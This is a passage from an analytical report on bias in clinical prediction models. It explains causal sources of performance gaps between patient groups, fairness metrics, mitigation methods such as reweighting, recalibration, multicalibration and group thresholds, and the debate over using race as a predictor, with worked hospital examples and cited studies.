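
Every score is right, and patients with the same history get the same score. The 26-point sensitivity gap arises because most of group A's readmissions are among patients whose records contain no warning sign.

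A model can also have a serious fault without a gap between groups. Suppose many patients in group B had earlier admissions at other hospitals, which this hospital's records don't show, so that 30% of the 750 group B patients without a recorded admission are readmitted. If developers train the model on both groups together without including group as an input, it will give everyone without a recorded admission a score of 19%, just under the threshold. It will flag 100 of group B's 325 readmitted patients, or 31%, the same as in group A. Sensitivity in the audit is equal, although the model has failed to flag 750 patients whose average risk is well above the threshold.

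### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues draw causal graphs to work out which gaps to expect. Arrows run from cause to effect, so an arrow goes from the inputs to the outcome when, for example, smoking leads to a heart attack, and from the outcome to the inputs when a disease produces symptoms or a shadow on an X-ray. The group itself is not drawn as a cause. A two-headed arrow, which stands for unmeasured factors such as poverty or pollution, connects it to whatever differs between groups. The table shows what the best possible model achieves in each situation, with invented medical examples.

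| What differs | Graph | Example | Calibrated in every group? | Equal sensitivity and false positive rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix ("covariate shift") | Group ↔ inputs → outcome | One group has more smokers, but smoking is equally risky in both | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The risk that goes with the same inputs ("outcome shift") | Inputs → outcome ↔ group | Smoking is equally common, but one group also breathes dirtier air | Only if the model uses the group | Not guaranteed |
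| How common the disease is ("label shift") | Group ↔ outcome → inputs | One group has more pneumonia, but it looks the same on X-rays | Only if the model uses the group | Yes, if the model does not use the group |
| How the disease shows itself ("presentation shift") | Outcome → inputs ↔ group | Heart attacks are equally common but cause different symptoms | Only if the model uses the group | Not guaranteed |

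Several of these differences can occur together. In the missing-admissions example, the groups differ both in patient mix and in the risk faced by patients with the same record.

The pneumonia example shows how improving a model can create a gap. If pneumonia looks the same in everyone, a model that uses only the X-ray will flag the same share of sick patients in each group. Adding the group as an input makes the scores more accurate because one group has more pneumonia. But this raises that group's scores, so the model now catches more of its sick patients and gives more of its healthy patients a false alarm.

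The best possible model that uses group membership is calibrated in every group, so poor calibration in any group means a better model exists. Good calibration is much weaker evidence about a model's quality. For the readmissions in the table above, a model could give every patient in group B a score of 17.5%, the group's average risk. It would be perfectly calibrated for group B but would flag none of its patients.

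### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to check whether a particular difference explains a gap. The audit team chooses a control variable, V, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the risk score. It trains a second model to estimate from V the probability that a patient belongs to the group, and weights every patient in the whole population by that probability. The weighted population then has the same mix of V as the group. The team calculates

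T = performance in the group − performance in the weighted population

with a confidence interval. If T is close to zero, the difference in V accounts for the gap.

In the invented hospital with complete records, sensitivity across both groups combined is 46%. Reweighting all the patients to match group B's share of earlier admissions raises it to 57%, the same as group B's sensitivity, so T is zero. When admissions are missing from the records, the reweighted sensitivity is 41% and group B's is 31%, so T is −10 points. T therefore shows the fault even though the two groups have equal sensitivity.

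This is a test of conditional independence, written (R, Y) ⊥ G ∣ V, which means that among patients with the same V, the group is unrelated to the score and the outcome. When V is the inputs and the model does not use the group, a nonzero T means that patients with the same inputs have different risks in different groups. When V is the risk score, a nonzero T means that patients with the same score have different risks in different groups.

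A gap, or the lack of one, means little unless the labels are correct and the data represent the patients the model will serve. The groups must also overlap in their inputs. If the inputs almost reveal a patient's group, few patients from different groups are similar enough to compare, and adjusting for the inputs can make any gap disappear. This is a particular problem with medical images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which neural networks recognised patients' racial identity from chest X-rays with high accuracy.

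Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and Californian census records, but not on hospital records. The results on simulated data generally matched the theory. In the census records, differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

### When the data leave patients out

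A weighted evaluation cannot correct for some of the reasons patients are missing from the data. Pfohl and colleagues add selection into the data to their graphs, with arrows from whatever affects a patient's chance of being included. If only the inputs or the group affect selection, the best model that uses the group stays calibrated for everyone. If only the outcome affects selection, that model's scores are wrong, but patients with the same score still have the same risk in every group. If both the outcome and the group affect selection, the model can be calibrated for every group in the data, yet its scores can be wrong by different amounts for different groups in the real population.

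In one of their simulations, the data include 80% of people without the outcome. They include 50% of people with the outcome in one group, but only 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 20%, the apparent risk in the first group is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 14%,

and the same calculation gives 7% in the other. An audit that used these data would find both scores correct. A hospital could face this problem if it tested a model only on patients with complete follow-up, and sick patients in one group were more likely to drop out. Finding it would take outside information, such as national death records or a follow-up of some of the excluded patients.

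### When "the groups differ" is an excuse

A developer could use these arguments to defend a bad model. Suppose a readmission model underestimates the risk of everyone with sickle cell disease because few patients in its training data had it. Most Americans with the disease are Black, so the error mainly harms Black patients. But when the audit team adjusts for diagnosis, it compares Black patients who have the disease with the few other patients who have it. The model is just as wrong for both, so T is zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that when groups differ only in patient mix, a model that doesn't use group membership passes the test however poor it is.

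Statistics alone cannot always show why scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that can be read as examples of lending. In one, the most accurate score uses the group itself, or a stand-in such as the language people speak at home. In the other, it uses only income, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. The outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both, so no test based on these three can tell profiling by group from prediction by income; doing so requires knowing what the inputs mean.

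Hardt and colleagues also argue that gaps matter even when the best possible model would leave them, because requiring equal error rates gives the developer an incentive to collect better inputs for the group that the model predicts poorly. In the invented hospital, group A's missed patients may have had warning signs that nobody recorded.

For chest X-rays, both explanations seem to be partly right. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* raised the concern that models wrongly declare under-served patients healthy, leaving them untreated. Glocker and colleagues re-examined such gaps in two public collections totalling 310,000 X-rays. In one collection, 38% of images from Black patients and 29% of those from White patients had no abnormal finding, and the Black patients were also younger. When they resampled the test images to balance race,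 age and disease rates, the gaps shrank but did not disappear. The remaining gaps could come from the models, from less accurate labels for some patients, or from differences that the resampling did not balance.

Blaming patient mix can also hide a mistake in the data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, applied an academic hospital's readmission model at a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new hospital's patients. The subgroup's loss appeared to come from patient mix, and the input most responsible was the number of emergency visits. The researchers then discovered that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After correcting this, they no longer found a significant loss from patient mix in any subgroup.

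A model may be unfit for some patients even when a performance gap reflects real differences between groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies (2024)* describes a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among heart failure patients. The drop came mainly from differences in patient mix, but the model was still wrong about nearly half of the heart failure patients.

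The most direct way to show that a model is at fault for a gap is to build a more accurate one. If retraining the model with more patients from the group, or with extra inputs, makes its predictions for that group clearly more accurate, the gap was at least partly avoidable, as with the CMS readmission model in Maryland. If serious attempts to improve the model fail and its scores are well calibrated for the group, patient mix becomes a more credible explanation. The hospital should still check how it extracts each input, and compare the label with independent evidence of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

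### Many measures, but only one of clinical benefit

Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. Only 19 of the measures were designed for health care. More than half (33) depend on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. They advise against reporting equalised odds as a single figure, because this merges two kinds of error, and prefer separate figures for the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. They also recommend comparing AUC only alongside calibration.

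Just one of the 63, subgroup net benefit, weighs the good that a model's flags do against the harm:

Net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

w is the odds at the decision threshold. A threshold of 20% gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the hospital would accept up to four unnecessary phone calls to reach one patient who needs help. In the example with missing admissions, the model correctly flags 100 of group B's 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 150, so its net benefit is 100 − 150 × 0.25 = 62.5 per 1,000. Calling everyone in group B would give 325 − 675 × 0.25 ≈ 156. If staff had time to call everyone, group B would be better off without the model, which the equal sensitivities did not show.

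In an example from the review, which used records from 477,558 people in the UK, adding ethnicity to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people. But net benefit is still calculated from predictions and recorded outcomes. It assumes that flagged patients get help and that the help works.

Matos and colleagues argue that hospitals should set a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality above all else. A developer can achieve equality by making the model worse for the group it serves best. The importance of a gap can also depend on the level of performance, since AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60. In the invented hospital, a minimum sensitivity of 50% would rule out the model for group A when the records are complete, and for both groups when group B's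 earlier admissions are missing.

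## Can bias be reduced by changing the data, the target or the training?

Developers can try to prevent bias by changing the label, the training data, the inputs or the loss function (the formula that training minimises). Each change can narrow a gap between groups, but in published tests the gap often narrowed partly because predictions got worse for one group.

### Choosing a better label

When a proxy label such as cost understates one group's needs, a more accurate model only reproduces the error more closely, so developers have to train on a different outcome. They can list the outcomes in the records, train a model on each one using the same inputs, and compare patients from different groups who have the same risk score. If one group is sicker at the same score, the label is probably the cause. In the cost study, training on active chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled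 the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

This comparison needs a trustworthy measure of health, which many data sets lack. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, which compares labels using about 1,000 patients. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. For each group and label, AEquity trains the autoencoder on larger and larger samples and fits a curve to the reconstruction errors. It estimates from the curve's shape how many patients a model needs to learn the group's patterns. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so one extra point means twice as many patients. Developers choose the label for which the groups' scores are closest.

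On data from the cost study, the scores of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was active chronic conditions. These results agree with the original study, but the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Similar scores also don't prove that a label measures need, because a label that missed the same illnesses in both groups could produce them too.

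### Collecting more data from one group

If a model does badly for a group because its training data include too few of that group's members, adding more of their records should help. Developers usually collect equal numbers from each group, but a group with more varied illnesses may need more than an equal share. AEquity therefore also calculates a score for the groups combined. If the combined score is lower than each group's own, the groups share patterns and a balanced sample is enough. If it is higher, developers should collect more data from the group whose own score is higher.

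Gulamali and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts death, using data from a US national health survey. They prioritised data from Black patients and changed the label from death within one year to death within five. The gap in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by up to 80%. But the scores they report are 7.0 for White patients, 6.6 for Black patients and 7.0 for both combined, so their rule does not explain why they prioritised Black patients. They also "collected" data by selecting records from an existing data set, whereas a hospital would have to recruit new patients, which costs money and may be difficult in communities that have reason to distrust medical research.

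### Reweighting and resampling

Without new patients, developers can make some of the existing ones count for more. Most risk models are trained to minimise a quantity called log loss. For patient i, with risk score rᵢ, it is

ℓᵢ = −log(rᵢ) if the patient has the outcome, and −log(1 − rᵢ) if not.

A readmitted patient adds 0.22 to the total if the model gave a score of 80%, but 1.61 if it gave 20%. Reweighting multiplies each patient's loss by a weight, wᵢ, before averaging over all N patients:

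L = (1/N) × Σ wᵢℓᵢ

Resampling has much the same effect. Developers copy records from a small group or drop records from a large one. Neither method adds information, and if 20 patients each count 40 times, the model may memorise details specific to those patients.

The simplest weight is a group's share of the population that the model will serve, divided by its share of the training data. A method called reweighing also takes the outcome into account. For group a and outcome y, the weight is

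w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

In the hospital from the start of this report, group B has 200 of the 1,000 patients and 40 of the 100 readmissions. Each readmitted patient in B gets a weight of (0.2 × 0.1)/0.04 = 0.5, and each one in A gets 1.33. Weighting changes the readmission rate in the training data from 20% in B and 7.5% in A to 10% in both. This helps if the difference in the labels comes from discrimination, but if group B really is sicker, it trains the model to underestimate that group's risk.

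Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested the simpler weights on a model that predicts readmission among people with diabetes. They also gave the model information about which entries were missing from each record. Across 20,203 test admissions, the largest gap in flagging rates between racial groups fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. But the lowest sensitivity in any racial group fell from 44% to 29% of the highest, though the confidence intervals were wide. The AUC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.640.

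In a second data set, which consisted of synthetic Medicare claims, the flagging gap widened from 69.3 to 73.0 points instead of narrowing. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the full method improved both accuracy and fairness, but the researchers could not reproduce that result when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Developers can also add the fairness gap itself to the loss. Sensitivity is awkward to use directly because it changes only when a patient's score crosses the decision threshold, while most training procedures need a quantity that changes smoothly. One substitute is the average risk score of the patients who have the outcome, written here as m_A for group A and m_B for group B. Training then minimises

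L + λ × (m_A − m_B)².

The developers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. If readmitted patients have an average score of 45% in group A and 35% in group B, the penalty is 0.01 × λ. With λ = 1 it has little effect, but with λ = 100 it adds 1 to a loss that might otherwise be about 0.3. Training can shrink the penalty by raising the scores of group B's readmitted patients or by lowering those of group A's, and either change reduces it equally.

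A related approach sets a limit, ε, on the gap:

minimise L, subject to |gap| ≤ ε.

One algorithm for reducing bias during training, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, measures the gaps between groups, changes the patients' weights to counteract them and trains again. After many rounds, it produces a set of models and picks one at random for each prediction. The same patient could therefore be flagged on one run and not on the next, which many hospitals would find hard to accept.

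*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested this algorithm and reweighing on 366,825 treatment episodes from US clinics. The models predict which patients will stop medication for opioid addiction too early. Early dropout was somewhat more common among Black patients (60%) than White patients (53%), but the gap in false positive rates was much larger. For the most accurate model, the published figures imply false positive rates of about 57% for Black patients and 30% for White patients.

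Reweighing cut that 27-point gap in false positive rates to 3 points, and the constrained algorithm cut it to 4.5. After reweighing, both groups' rates were between about 34% and 37%, so White patients had more false alarms than before. The original model's sensitivity had also been 23 points higher for Black patients, meaning it caught a larger share of those who did drop out. If a flag leads to a phone call or help with transport, closing the sensitivity gap by lowering the figure for Black patients would take help away from Black patients who need it.

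### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two models. The main model predicts readmission, and the second, called the adversary, tries to work out the patient's group from the main model's risk score or internal calculations. The developers alternate between them. They first adjust the adversary to reduce its own loss, L_adv, and then adjust the main model to minimise

L − α × L_adv,

where α sets how much weight to give to hiding the group. The main model improves on this measure by predicting readmission better or by making the adversary's guesses worse.

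If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores contain no information about group membership. This requirement is too strict when readmission is more common in one group, because accurate scores will then partly reveal the group. Developers can relax it by also giving the adversary the true outcome. The scores then only need to conceal the group among patients with the same outcome, which pushes the main model towards equalised odds.

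### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max(L_A, L_B, …), where L_g = (1/n_g) × Σ ℓᵢ over the n_g patients in group g.

A common algorithm gives each group a weight, q_g. At each step, it multiplies the weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η controls the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, Σ q_g × L_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.25 and 0.45. With η = 1, the weights become about 45% and 55% after one step, and they keep shifting towards the second group until its loss is no longer higher than the first group's.

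Unlike a fairness penalty, this method does not reward making predictions worse for the better-served group, though that can still happen as a side effect. It works poorly when one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available records, because training then concentrates on that group even when there is nothing more to learn.

An experiment at two Boston hospitals applied a similar idea to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Researchers trained the model to be accurate overall while minimising the highest share of missed admissions in any group defined by race, ethnicity and gender together. At the adult hospital, with 160,016 visits, this reduced the share of missed admissions in these groups by 11% compared with ordinary training. The reduction is relative, so a share of 30% would fall to about 27%. The result was 3.5% better than treating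 race and gender separately. At the children's hospital, with 22,222 visits, the reduction was 6.4%.

Accuracy hardly changed, with the AUC staying at 0.85 at the adult hospital and falling from 0.88 to 0.87 at the children's hospital. A separate calibration correction, applied after training, also worked better when it used groups that combined race and gender. At the adult hospital, it reduced these groups' calibration error by 21%, compared with 11% when it treated race and gender separately. The smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, made up 0.11% of adult visits, or roughly 180, so any estimate of the benefit to them is very uncertain.

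### How often do these methods work?

In their June 2026 review, Gadhoumi and colleagues found 35 studies of methods for reducing bias in clinical algorithms. Thirty studies reported success, three reported that the method was ineffective, and two reported no effect. Every method that rebalanced the data or altered the training procedure was reported as successful.

The 35 studies are good evidence that developers can narrow a chosen gap between groups when tested on past records, but weak evidence about which method is best or how much any of them helps patients. None of the studies tested its method in clinical use. Each team judged success by its own definition, and none consulted patients or clinicians about how large a reduction would matter. Studies in which the method fails are also less likely to be published. The review's search ended in November 2022 to exclude the era of large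 language models, so it also omits more than three years of work on ordinary prediction models.

Even the review's count of successes may be wrong. It lists the cost study as one of the two studies with no observed effect, although changing the label in that study greatly reduced the bias.

*Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) shows that whether an approach seems to reduce bias can depend on the measure. It compared six approaches using 191,943 births in Arkansas. All six improved accuracy, the share of correct predictions, for Black mothers. But five of them lowered sensitivity, the share of mothers with underweight babies whom the model flagged, for the same group. The original model's sensitivity was 82% for Black mothers and 61% for White mothers. Using a separate decision threshold for each race caused the largest drop, to 57% for Black mothers.

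Training a separate model for each race also lowered sensitivity for Black mothers, as did removing race from the inputs. Copying records until each race had the same number of births was the only approach that did not significantly reduce their sensitivity. None of the approaches significantly changed the AUC for any race.

Accuracy was a poor guide because only 14% of the Black mothers had an underweight baby, so a model that flagged none of them would have been 86% accurate. The model was meant to help offer extra support in pregnancy, where missing a mother does more harm than a false alarm, so the researchers recommended keeping the original model.

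### Should race be a predictor?

Many older clinical formulas include the patient's race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from these formulas.

The best-known case is the equation for kidney function. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), earlier equations raised the estimate for Black patients because their developers assumed that Black people had more muscle. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, puts the increase at around 16% to 21%. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would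 otherwise have been 18 was given 21 or 22, and could not start until their kidneys got worse.

The US transplant network later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026) cites research in which Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of credited waiting time and their transplant rate rose. In the Philadelphia area, 12 health systems agreed to drop race from four tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients had moved onto or up the transplant list since the systems adopted the new kidney equation.

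These are among the clearest benefits to patients of any change described here. But much of the gain in waiting time came from correcting past records, a step that has no equivalent for most prediction models. Adoption is also uneven, as McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity*.

A more general argument for removing race is that it is a crude substitute for the factors that affect a patient's risk. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out that racial categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry. If muscle mass matters, it is better to measure it than to infer it from race.

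The main argument for keeping race as a model input is accuracy, because a model without it can be poorly calibrated for some groups. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) lists this loss of precision among the objections hospitals should expect. It replies that tools should use the most relevant evidence about each patient instead of broad racial categories. This approach works only if the hospital has recorded the relevant factors, and the effects of discrimination or poor housing seldom appear in medical records.

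Removing race can also reduce care for the group the change is meant to help. The old kidney equation made Black patients look healthier, so removing race got them treatment sooner. An older US calculator of heart risk instead gave Black patients a higher risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which made doctors more likely to offer them statins. KFF describes this as possible overprescribing, which it would be if the calculator overstated their risk. If their risk really was higher, removing race would leave some of them without a useful drug. The newer PREVENT equations estimate heart risk without race, and Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, says race-neutral assessment became the rule in March 2026.

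Removing race from a machine learning model may change little because other inputs can act as proxies for it. When Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues removed race and other sensitive characteristics from their opioid models, overall accuracy stayed much the same and the gaps between groups remained. A hospital that is unsure whether to include race can train the model with and without it and compare calibration and sensitivity in each group.

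The hospital still needs to record race to make that comparison, whatever it decides. Medicare stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026). Medicare had used the data to adjust dialysis centres' death rates, so thousands of centres could now appear better or worse even if their care has not changed.

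### Chest X-rays and the move to another hospital

The disputed 2021 chest X-ray study described in the previous section reported that models were more likely to miss disease in patients who were Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Another question was whether a model made fairer at one hospital would stay fair at another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that imaging models use demographic shortcuts, signs of a patient's age, sex or race that happen to correlate with disease in the training images. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between patient groups on images from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on images from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in new settings. A developer who picks the model with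 the smallest gap on local data may therefore pick the wrong one for other hospitals.

Gulamali and colleagues have since tried to narrow the gaps by choosing which X-rays to train on. For each of nine findings, they used AEquity to decide whether to add images from both Black and White patients or mainly from one group. These are some of the AUCs.

| Finding | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
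|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Lung filled with fluid or other material (consolidation) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The gap between Black and White patients shrank for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%. For atelectasis, the model improved for Black patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation it got worse for both groups. The test patients were separate but came from the same collection of images, so the results don't show whether the gaps would also shrink at another hospital.

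They also repeated the experiment with a larger and more accurate type of model. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended the same mix of patients as ordinary sampling, so it made no difference. The best result was for pneumonia, where the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 and stayed the same for White patients. Switching to the larger model had already raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.64 to 0.77, about ten times the gain from choosing the training images.

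## Can a finished model be corrected by recalibration or group thresholds?

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it or change its label, so it can't use most of the methods in the previous section. It can still recalibrate the model's risk scores or set different decision thresholds for different groups. Either method requires only the scores, the patients' outcomes and their group membership.

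Many hospitals use predictive models that other companies built and that they may be unable to retrain. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, 74% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health record, 68% had tools from other companies, and 55% had developed some themselves. These are shares of hospitals, so they don't show how many of its models a typical hospital could retrain. Hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models.

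### Recalibration

Recalibration works on the log-odds of a risk, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line between old and new scores:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The intercept-only version fixes b at 1 and estimates a, which moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The full version, also called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, estimates both a and b. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 10% becomes 25% and 90% becomes 75%.

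Suppose a model gives all 200 patients in group B a score of 10%, but 30 of them (15%) have the outcome. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197 and those of 15% are −1.735, so the shift needed to recalibrate the scores is a = 0.46. If the model then gives a new group B patient a score of 20%, the same shift raises the log-odds from −1.386 to −0.924, which makes the recalibrated score about 28%.

The hospital can estimate a and b once for everyone or separately for each group. Suppose the model also gave 800 patients in group A a score of 10%, and 70 of them had the outcome. Across both groups, 100 of 1,000 patients had it, which matches the predicted 10%. Recalibrating on everyone together would change nothing, so the model would still underestimate group B's risk.

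Fitting each group separately takes more data. For n patients with event rate p, the standard error of the shift is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), which is 0.20 for 200 patients with a 15% event rate. The true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.85, which would give the patient with the 20% score a corrected risk between 21% and 37%. For a much smaller group, the correction could easily leave a larger error than the original one.

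*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compared full and intercept-only recalibration of a model in use at a large New York health system. Full recalibration generally did better, both overall and across patient subgroups. The study did not compare either method with retraining the model.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients within a group in the same order, so it can't change the group's AUC, however much data is used to fit it. If the model can't distinguish which patients in group B are likely to be readmitted, recalibration will correct the group's average predicted risk but won't identify the patients who need help.

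Recalibration can also carry errors in the records into the model's scores. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why it was miscalibrated. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease risk, which was developed in a mostly White population. The model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In each case, researchers replaced the original population's average risk factors and disease rate with local ones, without discussing the cause of the error.

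The cause matters because the recorded outcomes may be wrong. If group B's patients often return to a different hospital, the first hospital's records will show too few readmissions, and recalibrating to those records will lower risk scores that were correct. Recalibration would not have helped with the cost-based algorithm either, because the costs it predicted were already close to correct for both Black and White patients.

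### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by race and then by sex can still leave the scores wrong for Black women. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. The algorithm adjusts a finished model as follows:

1. List the groups, such as women, Black patients, Black women and people over 75.
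2. Divide the risk scores into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
3. In each band of each group, compare the average score with the share of patients who had the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, move those patients' scores by the difference.
5. Repeat until no band in any group fails.

For example, women in the 10–20% band might have an average score of 14% but an observed risk of 18%, so the algorithm adds 4 points to each of their scores. Some of these women are over 75, and the change may make scores for the over-75 group too high, so the algorithm has to check every group again. Wider bands also weaken the guarantee. According to *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), the version that returns one score per band guarantees calibration only to within the tolerance plus the width of a band, which is 11 points for a tolerance of 1 point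 and bands of 10 points.

An early medical use of multicalibration was to make up for missing patient data, and had little to do with fairness. In 2020, the developers of a COVID-19 model had no individual patient records of the disease to train it on. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how they adjusted a baseline model's predictions to match published death rates by age and sex. They had also planned to use death rates for people with particular illnesses, but doubted the quality of the data. A hospital with few patients from a group could use published rates in the same way, if it had reason to think they applied to its own patients.

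Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested an adapted version of the algorithm on two widely used risk calculators. They used data from 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict heart attacks and strokes, and 1,116,324 for FRAX, which predicts fractures. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both calculators were well calibrated overall but poorly in many of these groups.

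The researchers compared average predicted risk with observed risk in each group. Multicalibration reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. Variance is a squared quantity, so the standard deviation fell by less, about 89% and 76%.

The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that the algorithm was tested on new patients, but from the same population as those used to fit it. It also notes that the smallest group allowed was 5,000 patients. Few hospitals have that many in each combination of age, ethnicity and income, and the study can't show how the method performs on smaller groups.

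Some of the same researchers later tested whether the benefit lasts when the population changes. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) used multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that the average score be right in each group but not necessarily in each band of scores. In two experiments, one simulating a change of place and time and the other a change caused by migration, the correction reduced the average calibration error across groups by 71.8% in the new population.

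Results from smaller data sets are more modest. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment at two Boston emergency departments described in the previous section. It set a tolerance of 1 point for calibration error among the patients used for fitting. Among other patients, the average calibration error in groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender stayed far above that level, falling from 8.3 to 6.5 points at the adult hospital and from 11.1 to 8.0 at the children's hospital. Some of the remaining error may be noise, because a small group can look miscalibrated by chance.

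The algorithm also ignored groups below 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting corrections to very few people. At the adult hospital, the smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, was barely above this limit. If the limit applied to each band of scores within a group, as the paper's description suggests, the algorithm would have skipped most of that group's bands.

### Group thresholds and reject option classification

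A hospital can also leave the scores unchanged and set a different threshold for flagging patients in each group. In the first example in this report, one version of the model flagged 44 of group A's 60 readmitted patients (73%) and 16 of group B's 40 (40%). To equalise sensitivity, the hospital finds the 29th-highest score among group B's 40 readmitted patients. If that score is 13%, it sets group B's threshold at 13% and leaves group A's at 20%. The model then flags 29 of the 40 (73%), along with the group B patients who scored between 13% and 20% but were not readmitted.

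One threshold per group is usually not enough to equalise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds can therefore choose at random between two thresholds for each patient in a group. Two patients from the same group with the same score may then get different decisions by chance.

Reject option classification changes decisions only near the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the hospital might choose a band from 15% to 25%. Within the band, it flags every patient from the group that the model misses more often and nobody from the other group. With two groups, this is the same as setting a threshold of 15% for the first group and 25% for the second. This method is less flexible than choosing each threshold freely, and it always removes flags from the better-served group.

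NYC Health + Hospitals, a public system that serves many poor and uninsured patients, tried both methods on two models in its electronic records, one predicting emergency visits for asthma and the other predicting unplanned readmissions. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, first measured equal opportunity differences by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest gaps were by race and ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model, so they corrected those.

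The team set three criteria for success. Every group's equal opportunity difference had to be under 5 percentage points, accuracy had to fall by less than 10%, and the number of alerts had to change by less than 20%. Group thresholds met all three, and reject option classification did not.

The limit on alerts is useful because it keeps the workload manageable. If a model flagged 150 patients before the correction, it would have to flag between 120 and 180 afterwards. The limit on accuracy is a weaker safeguard because, as in the birth weight study, a model can be accurate while flagging nobody. None of the criteria requires the model to improve for the worse-served group, so a hospital could meet them by missing more patients in the other groups. The criteria also don't measure whether patients had fewer asthma attacks or readmissions.

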